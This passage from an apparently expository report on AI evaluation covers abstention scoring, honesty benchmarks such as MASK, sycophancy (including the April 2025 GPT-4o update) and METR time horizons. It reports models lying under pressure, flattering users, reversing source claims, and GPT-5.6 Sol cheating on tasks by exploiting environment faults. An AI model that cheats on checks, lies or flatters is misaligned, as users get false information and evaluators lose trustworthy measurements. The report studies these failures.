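GPT-5-mini also seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. The instruction made it answer another 61.7% of the questions, which raised its correct answers by 5.8 points and its errors by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had first declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. But it still answered too often for a penalty of 1. Under that penalty, its answers with no rule stated would have scored −4.8 points per 100 questions, and o4-mini's would have scored −56.2.

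### An error check that accuracy discourages

A developer can reduce false answers by adding a check before the model responds. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple one on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models that were at the frontier in early 2026. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it replies "I don't know". The check works because a model that invents a fact will often invent a different one the second time.

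The table gives each model's average score per question, first without the check and then with it. For the two columns with an open rubric, the researchers added the scoring rule to each question.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | L = 1, no rule stated | Accuracy, open rubric | L = 1, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
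| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the questions stated no rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy. The score at L = 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the first two columns also give the error rates. With the check, Grok 4's errors fell from 47% of questions to 15%, and its correct answers from 49% to 36%. The check removed more than two errors for each correct answer lost, but a developer judged on accuracy would have had a reason to leave the check out.

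With an open rubric, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty the researchers tried, including zero. This reversal had two separate causes. At L = 1, the penalty alone was enough, since the check already helped in the second column, before the researchers told the models anything about scoring. At L = 0, the instructions forbade abstaining, so the check changed and the model compared its two answers and gave the better one. The small accuracy gains under the open rubric therefore come from choosing between two guesses and don't show that accuracy rewards abstaining.

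Stating the rule changed the models' scores and their order. Without the check, all four models scored higher at L = 1 when the question included the rule, and Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 was last on accuracy, partly because it left about a third of the questions unanswered. It moved to second place under a penalty of 1 that the questions did not mention, and back to last when they stated the penalty. The gaps between the lower three models were small, and Kalai and colleagues ran the models at their default settings and did not set out to rank them.

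At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though they were shown the rule, because they answered many questions they should have declined. Other tests suggest this is common. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites an index with a penalty of 1 on which only three of 36 models scored above zero.

Kalai and colleagues also see an advantage in tests that don't state the scoring rule, because users seldom state one either. Someone who asks about a drug dose doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. An open rubric measures whether a model can adapt to a stated penalty, but in ordinary use the model must estimate how serious an error would be.

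### Abstaining more often without following the rule

A model that abstains more after an evaluator states a penalty may be comparing its chance of being right with the threshold, or it may be reacting to the mention of abstaining. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) designed an experiment to separate these explanations.

Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They came from four training recipes, each at three successive stages. The questions asked for short factual answers, and the prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain below a given probability of being correct and how many points an abstention earns. In half of the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". On 500 questions, the average abstention rates were as follows:

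| | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although under the rule a higher threshold should raise abstention. Other wordings also affected abstention more than the threshold did. Telling the models they could say "I don't know", without giving a threshold, produced 55% abstention.

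The flat second row is not conclusive by itself, because abstention was already at 93% and had little room to rise. A model that gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right would also be right to decline them at every threshold. Moon notes that the results with the added line mostly fit this explanation. But such low estimates would have been too pessimistic. Moon also applied the threshold outside the models, using the models' own judgements of their answers, corrected against known results. At t = 0.5, the models then answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. Moon tested four other open models as well, whose abstention rates with the added line were only 38 to 66%. Raising the threshold increased these rates by at most 3.4 points.

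Stronger evidence comes from decisions on individual questions. A model that declines a question at a threshold of t = 0.5 should also decline it at t = 0.9, unless its estimate of its chance of being right has changed. Without the added line, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% in the worst case. Moon could not rule out that the stated threshold changed the models' estimates, or that some reversals were noise.

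To follow the rule, a model must treat abstaining as an available reply, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. To test the comparison separately, Moon showed the model one of its own answers, gave the probability that it was correct, stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the probability is 0.8, for example, a model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a measure where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037.

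Two other open models did better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when these models had to decide whether to answer without being given a probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could use a probability in the prompt without applying the same reasoning to their own answers.

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) had found a similar gap in six older commercial models. In one condition, a correct answer earned nothing and an error lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. The models refused only 6 to 42% of a set of difficult science questions. When the researchers presented the same choice as a pure gamble, with no question to answer, the models refused 93 to 99% of the time, so poor arithmetic does not explain why they answered so many of the science questions.

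Splitting the task into separate requests helped. The model first answered the question, then estimated its confidence, and finally weighed the possible gain against the loss. On the science questions with a penalty of 8, this raised GPT-4o's average score from −3.21 to −0.05, which is still slightly worse than never answering.

### Checking which questions a model declines

An evaluator also cannot tell from an abstention rate whether a model declined the right questions. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks this by first letting the model abstain and then requiring its best guess on every question it declined. If those guesses are right as often as the answers it chose to give, its abstentions carried no information about what it knew. Such a model can still reduce its errors by abstaining, but it also withholds many answers that users could have relied on.

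The evaluator also has to recognize abstentions, including replies that discuss a question at length but never commit to an answer. In Moon's tests with the rule alone, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7% abstained without declaring it there. A program that looked for "I don't know" at the start of each reply would have missed more than a third of the abstentions and graded most of those as errors.

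Moon then trained one of the models, OLMo 3, to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5, but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%. Adding a request to keep the reply to a few words raised that to more than 93%, although the rule was unchanged. An evaluator could therefore have called the same model very cautious or very reckless, depending on whether the prompt included that request.

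Training with four thresholds instead of two fixed much of this. The model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, including at values it had not seen in training. When asked for a short reply, it still answered almost everything. Moon trained this version only once.

### How far the small models support claims about large ones

Moon's 12 versions are successive stages of four recipes, two of which are nearly the same, so they are not 12 independent pieces of evidence. The models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the questions all call for short factual answers.

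Kalai and colleagues report that their four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. Only the number in the rule changed, so the mention of abstaining cannot explain the increase. When Moon tried four of the small models on a newer edition of SimpleQA, none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. Moon's finding that the threshold has almost no effect therefore does not extend to those frontier models. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, both the small and the frontier models scored worse than a model that always abstains.

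Some large commercial models also ignored the penalty, so size is not the whole explanation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, stated penalties from 0.1 to 100, which correspond to thresholds from 9% to 99%. Models including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered nearly everything, and their abstention rates hardly changed with the penalty. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

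The models' stated confidence contained useful information. At penalties of 10 or more on the very difficult benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's decisions to answer or abstain agreed with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. When the researchers applied the threshold to that confidence themselves, the model's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty.

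GPT-5-mini left 63% of SimpleQA questions unanswered when no penalty was stated. How often it abstains seems to depend more on the kind of question than on the stated penalty for an error. Wang and colleagues described the scoring rule as a penalty, while Kalai and colleagues described it as a reward for abstaining. This probably doesn't explain why their results differ, because Kalai and colleagues got similar scores when they tried the penalty wording in a small test. Differences between the models and between the questions are more likely explanations.

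Moon's results show that abstention can rise sharply even in models whose decisions barely depend on the threshold. Before crediting a frontier model with following the rule, an evaluator therefore has to vary the threshold while keeping the wording fixed, and check that the model's decisions on each question are consistent. Kalai and colleagues varied the threshold with fixed wording but did not report a consistency check. Models released since these tests may follow a stated rule better, and the same two checks would show whether they do.

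### Penalties that the system does not know about

Evaluators often add a penalty after the models have answered. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's own documents. They did not tell the products about the scoring and later subtracted 4 points for each error. The product built on Google's Gemini had the highest accuracy, 96.8% against 94.8% for OpenAI's product, but after the penalty OpenAI's led by 0.862 to 0.793.

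A second rule widened this gap. The documents did not contain the answer to 18 of the 1,000 questions, and the researchers counted any answer to these as an error, even a true one. Without that rule, the scores would have been about 0.87 and 0.85. At a penalty of 1, the rule would have decided which product ranked first, since Gemini's product would have stayed ahead without it.

The researchers work for the company that sells the third product, which came last on both measures. Their test measures how cautious the products are as sold, which is what a buyer needs to know. It doesn't show whether the Gemini product could have declined more often if someone had told it the penalty for an error.

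A long report can do what the user asked and still contain false statements, unlike a short factual answer, which is right or wrong as a whole. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 agents on 230 financial requests taken from real use. Each agent was a model combined with a program that gives it tools and manages its work. Each response first received a score out of 100 for how well it met a list of criteria for that request. Another model then checked the individual claims against the agent's records and outside sources. The researchers deducted 3, 12 or 25 points for a false claim, depending on how badly it damaged the response.

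| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run with Pi | GPT-5.6 Sol, run with Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the check | 95.42 (1st) | 89.47 (5th) |
| Score after the check | 87.84 (4th) | 89.20 (1st) |
| Responses with at least one hallucinated claim | 41.7% | 3.0% |

The DeepSeek agent lost 7.58 points and the GPT agent lost 0.27. When the scores before and after the check ranked a pair of responses in opposite orders, financial experts agreed with the later score 66.1% of the time and with the earlier one 19.9% of the time. The exact order of the top three agents is less informative, because they finished within 0.6 points of one another and neighbouring scores may differ by chance.

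The result also depends on which claims the evaluator penalizes. Zhou and colleagues call a claim hallucinated if the agent's records do not support it and outside evidence contradicts it. They deduct points only for claims that the evidence contradicts, so a true claim loses no points even if the records do not support it. Penalizing every unsupported claim would have penalized many true ones, since between 43% and 91% of each agent's unsupported claims turned out to be true.

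Such a rule could also have changed which agents looked careful. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucinated claim in 0.9% of its responses, but 14.8% of its claims were true statements that its records did not support. For the DeepSeek agent in the table, that share was 1.5%. An evaluator who wanted every statement traced to a source would trust Astra less than the DeepSeek agent, while one who mainly wanted to avoid false statements would trust Astra more.

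The score also doesn't penalize claims that the checker could neither confirm nor refute. If a developer trained an agent on this score, the agent could avoid penalties by replacing false statements with ones that nobody can check.

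## When does training for approval distort a measure of honesty?

A model is honest when it says what it believes, and accurate when its beliefs are true. Let B be the model's belief, S its statement and T the truth. Honesty means that S agrees with B, and accuracy means that B agrees with T. An ordinary factual test compares S with T and leaves out B, so it mixes the two qualities. For a yes-or-no question there are four cases:

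| The model's belief | Its statement | Honest? | Result on a factual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Agrees with the belief | Yes | Right |
| True | Contradicts the belief | No | Wrong |
| False | Agrees with the belief | Yes | Wrong |
| False | Contradicts the belief | No | Right |

A model that sincerely states a false belief fails a factual test and can look dishonest, while a model that lies about a false belief passes if the lie happens to be true. A knowledgeable liar can also pass, because it has no reason to lie on most factual tests. For example, a model that would deceive a customer to make a sale may still answer every trivia question correctly.

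*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy using 1,500 examples. Each contains a factual claim, the truth about it, neutral questions and a "pressure prompt" describing a situation where the truth is inconvenient. The evaluator asks the tested model the neutral question three times, and adds two indirect questions if the claim is a yes-or-no matter. Another model identifies the position each reply takes. If the answers to the neutral and indirect questions are consistent, they count as the tested model's belief, and a program compares that belief with the reply given under pressure. A reply that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, but an evasive reply does not, and neither does any reply from a model with no consistent belief.

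Among the leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Part of the second correlation may come from the scoring. Larger models also passed the consistency checks more often, which gave them more chances to be counted as lying. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 60% of the claims and a large model on 90%, and each contradicts half of its beliefs under pressure. Their lie rates across all claims would be 30% and 45%, even though they contradict their beliefs at the same rate.

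Not all later users of MASK compute the same score. Ren and colleagues define honesty as 1 minus the share of lies, so an evasive reply counts the same as an honest one. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the share of honest replies, plus a normalized version that counts only the examples where the model's belief is known. A model with 40 honest replies, 25 lies, 20 evasions and 15 examples without a consistent belief would score 75% by the first definition, 40% by the second and 47% by the third.

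A high score on MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure, is also weak evidence of how well the model can deceive when that is its task. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won a game as the impostor, a role that requires deceiving the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores but won about as often as the average model.

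### A model that always pleases

Even a test that compares statements with beliefs can fail if it has the wrong mix of questions. Suppose the true answer to 90 of 100 questions is also the one the user wants to hear. One model knows all the true answers but always gives the answer the user wants to hear. Another says what it believes and is right 80% of the time on both kinds of question.

| | Truth is pleasing (90 questions) | Truth is unwelcome (10 questions) | Whole test |
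|---|---|---|---|
| Always pleases | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Says what it believes | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first model scores ten points higher. Comparing its answers with its beliefs would still make it look 90% honest, since the two agree on the same 90 questions. Only the ten questions on which truth and approval conflict can separate the models, and ten is a small sample. A model that tells the unwelcome truth half the time could easily get anywhere from two to eight of them right.

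*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a small model, Llama-3-8b, tested before and after reinforcement learning for immediate user satisfaction. The model acted as a shopping assistant. Its private information showed whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, except when no value was recorded. Another model classified what the assistant told the customer.

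| What the assistant knew | Correct claims before training | Correct claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacks the feature | 61.9% | 25.8% |
| No information | 62.3% | 9.7% |

In a test where the product has the feature in 90 of 100 cases and lacks it in the other ten, these rates imply that accuracy would rise from 84.9% to 90.6%. If it had the feature in 50 cases and lacked it in 50, accuracy would fall from 74.7% to 61.8%. The training appears to improve accuracy whenever the product has the feature in more than about 78% of cases.

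The model seems to have kept its knowledge. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question, and calculated how closely its claims followed them. Their index of indifference to truth is

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

and it rose by 0.285 after training. The absolute value means that a model that always states the opposite of its belief gets the same index, 0, as a perfectly honest one, so an evaluator also has to check the sign of the correlation. The models were small and the training rewarded only immediate satisfaction, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models, whose training combines many rewards.

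### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It had already acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

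The company had tested the model in several ways before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, programming, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Did not block the release |
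| Conversations with expert testers | General behaviour | Some felt that it was slightly off |

None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial could not make up for this, because it recorded the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. Both the reward and the trial's measure had moved away from what OpenAI wanted. The testers' doubts were the only warning, and OpenAI overruled them because the other results were positive.

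The case is good evidence that the checks failed, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure. It is weaker evidence about what caused the model's behavior, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the new reward.

### Training for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran a controlled experiment to isolate the effect of training models to sound warmer. They took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style while keeping its content, and trained five models to imitate the results. They tested each model before and after this training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

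The warm models made more errors on all four. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. It also depended on what else the user wrote:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong answer that the user believes | 11.0 |
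| A wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on two standard benchmarks, MMLU (broad knowledge) and GSM8K (mathematics). The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who checked only these scores would have missed the problem in the other four models and concluded that only their style had changed.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so further training does not by itself explain the warm models' errors. Shorter replies don't explain them either, since the gap was still 7 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

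These models learned by imitating warm replies and received no reward for approval, so sycophancy can arise without thumbs-up ratings. This may be because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other. The researchers measured errors and did not establish what the models believed. The stable MMLU scores make a general loss of knowledge unlikely in the four larger models, but they don't show that a warm model knew the right answer to each question it got wrong.

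### When correcting a source counts as an error

Users sometimes want to know what a document claims, whether or not the claim is true. A doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's account needs the symptoms the patient reported, even if they make no medical sense. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models report such claims as written, using 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the main claim. One version agreed with what models generally believe and the other contradicted it. A summary passed if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a clearly separate disclaimer.

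All 22 model versions were more faithful to documents they agreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. It was faithful to about 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of the others. On a test where it agreed with nine of every ten documents, it would score about 96%. Zahraei and colleagues point out that existing faithfulness benchmarks miss this problem because they use uncontroversial sources.

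A fact checker could even count these failures as successes. Suppose a document claims that a safe vaccine is dangerous, and the summary reports that the document found it safe. The summary is right about the vaccine but wrong about the document, so the result depends on which of the two the evaluator grades.

Much of the gap appeared when developers trained models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, an open model, the gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points at this stage. On safety topics, the share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that merely softened it rose from 2.3% to 4.9%. A softened claim at least gives readers a hint that the model disagrees.

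The researchers then retrained a smaller model without the safety data. Its faithfulness on safety topics improved by 7.5 points after the preference stage, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, because faithfulness on factual and mathematical topics got slightly worse. Safety training therefore explains part of the effect, and some of the rest probably comes from models relying on their own knowledge instead of the document. The artificial documents may also have made reversals look more common than they are in practice. When seven models summarized 328 real posts containing health misinformation, they were often unfaithful, but most of the unfaithful responses softened a claim, and only two of all 4,592 responses silently reversed one.

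### The AI advisors that an analysis misread

An evaluator can ask suitable questions and still draw a false conclusion when converting the answers to numbers. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) describe making this mistake in *Truthful AI Advisors*. They gave models the role of an advisor who sees a number x between 0 and 1 and sends a message to someone who must guess it. The guesser wants the guess to equal x, but the advisor does best if the guess is x + b, where b is a known bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the guess and their own ideal.

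In economic theory, an advisor with a known bias cannot credibly send exact figures, because the guesser expects exaggeration. At best, the advisor can say which of several intervals contains x, and the number of intervals falls as the bias grows. With a bias of b = 0.01, there can be seven intervals, each 4b wider than the one before. With b = 0.12, there can be two, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1.

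The models mostly used a simpler strategy and announced x + b. If x was 0.50 and the bias 0.12, a typical message was 0.62. The message is false if the guesser takes it literally, but a guesser who has learned the pattern can subtract 0.12 and recover x, so whether it is honest depends on the measure. On a scale where 0 means no information about x and 1 means full information, the messages at this bias averaged 0.815, compared with the theoretical value of 0.183.

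The researchers fixed their analysis before collecting the first 12,000 messages, from four models. They later added four reasoning models and new prompts, for a total of 39,569 calls. Some of the new prompts told the models how many intervals the theory allows. The models then replied in several formats, such as "Interval 7", a range like [0.51, 0.74], or a single number. The original program took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line to all these numbers, so it treated the label 7 and the endpoint 0.51 as values on the same scale.

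GPT-5.5 was the most visibly affected. At b = 0.01, it stated the theory's intervals to six decimal places in 80% of its messages, but the program recorded it as an advisor that distinguished only two intervals.

| GPT-5.5 at b = 0.01 | Original program | Corrected program | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of intervals | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Information about x | 0.170 | 0.540 | 0.529 |

A second error, in the rule for counting intervals, made the first harder to notice. The rule penalized each extra interval so heavily that the count could never exceed two, even for an advisor that followed the theory perfectly.

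The researchers read the intervals directly from the messages and checked them against the theory, with no fitted model in between. This revealed a division among the models that the original program did not show. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84 to 99% of messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%. The other two reasoning models did so in 20 to 64%, and the four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

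Fixing an analysis in advance prevents researchers from choosing the method that gives the most attractive result, but it does not ensure that the method can handle answers in an unexpected format. The corrected results also do not show that the models are honest by disposition, since being vague would not have helped them. Using the theory's intervals usually increased the advisor's own loss in this experiment, because the guesser was a statistical program that had already learned to correct for the bias.

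The labels used to judge a detector of sycophancy can cause a similar confusion. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) examined 720 replies, half of them written under prompts meant to induce sycophancy or one of two other faults. The fault appeared in only 61% of that half. A small specialized model was better than a leading general model at telling which prompt a reply came from, but worse at telling whether the fault had appeared. The general model's disadvantage on the first task disappeared when it could give a degree of confidence instead of only a yes-or-no verdict. An AI judge labeled whether the fault had appeared, so the second comparison partly measures agreement between AI models.

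### What an evaluator can infer about belief

Every test of honesty needs a way to establish what a model believes, and some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs at all. Ren and colleagues avoid the general question by treating consistent answers to neutral questions as beliefs. On this definition, their basic finding is hard to dispute, since the models gave one answer when asked plainly and a different one under pressure. Calling the second answer a lie requires more, including an intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues wrote their examples so that a false reply would plausibly mislead someone, but they did not check in each case whether the model intended to mislead.

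*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that some of these replies may be role-play. In one MASK example, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that it was, and described its own rigid posture and steady voice as if writing a novel. MASK would count this as a lie, but if the model was only acting a part, it wasn't deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues also asked four models whether such prompts resembled ones they would receive in real use. Three judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users, though the question itself may have made them more likely to judge prompts implausible.

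Ren and colleagues offer some evidence for their interpretation. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier reply had been true, its answer agreed with MASK's label in 83.6% of cases. This shows that the model could usually tell which of its statements were false, but it doesn't rule out role-play, because a model playing a role would also admit afterward that what it said was untrue.

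A prompt can also change the belief itself. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, a single request to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. If the Qwen prompt changed what the model believed about itself, its claim to be Qwen was a sincere mistake, but an evaluator who had measured the belief before giving the prompt would have recorded a lie.

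Under Smith and colleagues' practical definition, a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour. Observers can guess an animal's goal, such as food, and infer its belief from its action, but they are often unsure of both the goal and the belief of a language model. In a plain conversation, they can only compare its statements with more of its statements, and they have no obvious way to decide which one expresses the belief.

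On this view, "belief" is meaningful, but there is sometimes no definite answer to what a model believes, so the strength of a charge of dishonesty depends on the evidence. The case against the shopping assistant is fairly strong, because its instructions included the product's features and its multiple-choice answers still reflected them, while the case against the secret agent is weak. Models that act as well as talk could provide better evidence. If a programming agent reports that its code works but also adds a workaround for a bug it has not mentioned, the workaround gives the evaluator evidence of what the agent believed without having to ask it.

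## How do rules about what counts change estimates of what a model can do?

An evaluator can test a model's program by running it, without knowing what the model believed. But the evaluator still has to decide what counts as a solution, which tasks belong in the test, and how to treat solutions that broke the rules. In one 2026 evaluation, the treatment of rule-breaking solutions changed the estimate of a model's ability more than twentyfold.

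### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experts to attempt most of its tasks, over a hundred in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to task length. One way to write such a curve is

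p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. If t equals h, p is one half.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, which imply a β of about 0.83. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 36% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon and a 20% chance of completing a 12-hour task. Because the curve falls slowly, a modest change in success on long tasks changes the horizon a lot.

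The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes human experts, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The experts had not seen the project before, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours.

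METR's suite contains few very long tasks, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The problem persists. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes in its full title the words "are getting harder to measure", referring to those capabilities.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. Some of the model's solutions exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program. METR normally counts such solutions as failures, but it also calculated the horizon under two other rules.

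| Treatment of disallowed solutions | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Removed | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. The second and third are far above the 16-hour limit, and the interval around the first extends well past it. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on detecting disallowed solutions, because an undetected one counts as an ordinary success. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might have changed the model's horizon.

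The choice of rule also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR did conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

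The same decision had mattered much less in November 2025, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A monitoring program flagged 27 of 385 runs, and people who read them confirmed 14 as cheating. Counting those 14, fewer than 4% of all runs, as failures lowered the horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

METR also found seven tasks that were faulty, for example because they were ambiguous. Removing them raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting the cheating runs as successes raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs, and acknowledged that this biases the result upward. But removing the seven tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about the same percentage, so it barely affected the comparison between the two models.

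### Why removing a run is not neutral

An invented example with ten long tasks shows how the three rules work. Suppose a model solves three tasks cleanly, fails three, and produces disallowed solutions to the other four. The last column of the table assumes that each task takes an expert 16 hours and that the curve is as steep as GPT-5's. It comes from rearranging the formula above:

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

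| Treatment of the four disallowed solutions | Successes | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 3 of 10 | 30% | 5.8 hours |
| Removed | 3 of 6 | 50% | 16 hours |
| Counted as successes | 7 of 10 | 70% | 44 hours |

The highest horizon is almost eight times the lowest. An actual fit can spread the horizons further apart, because it also estimates the curve's steepness. Extra successes on the longest tasks make the curve flatter, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks in the suite, the curve reaches 50% beyond them, where there are no results to check it against.

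Removing the four runs may look like a compromise between the two other rules, but it makes an assumption of its own. Let q be the share of those four tasks that the model would have solved if cheating had been impossible. Its honest success rate is then

(3 + 4q) / 10

Counting the four as failures sets q, the assumed success rate on them, to 0, and counting them as successes sets it to 1. Removing them gives the same answer as q = 0.5, so it is equivalent to assuming that the model would have solved two of the four, the same proportion as in the remaining six.

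This would be reasonable if the model cheated at random. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, q would be near 0 and removal would overstate its ability. If it cheats because the shortcut is quicker, it might have solved most of the four tasks properly, and removal would understate its ability. The evaluator can find out only by closing the loophole and running the tasks again.

Removing the attempts in which a model cheated can raise its score. Suppose two models can each solve the same three of ten tasks. One tries the other seven honestly, fails, and scores 30%. The other cheats on those seven, so the evaluator removes them, and the model scores 100% on the remaining three.

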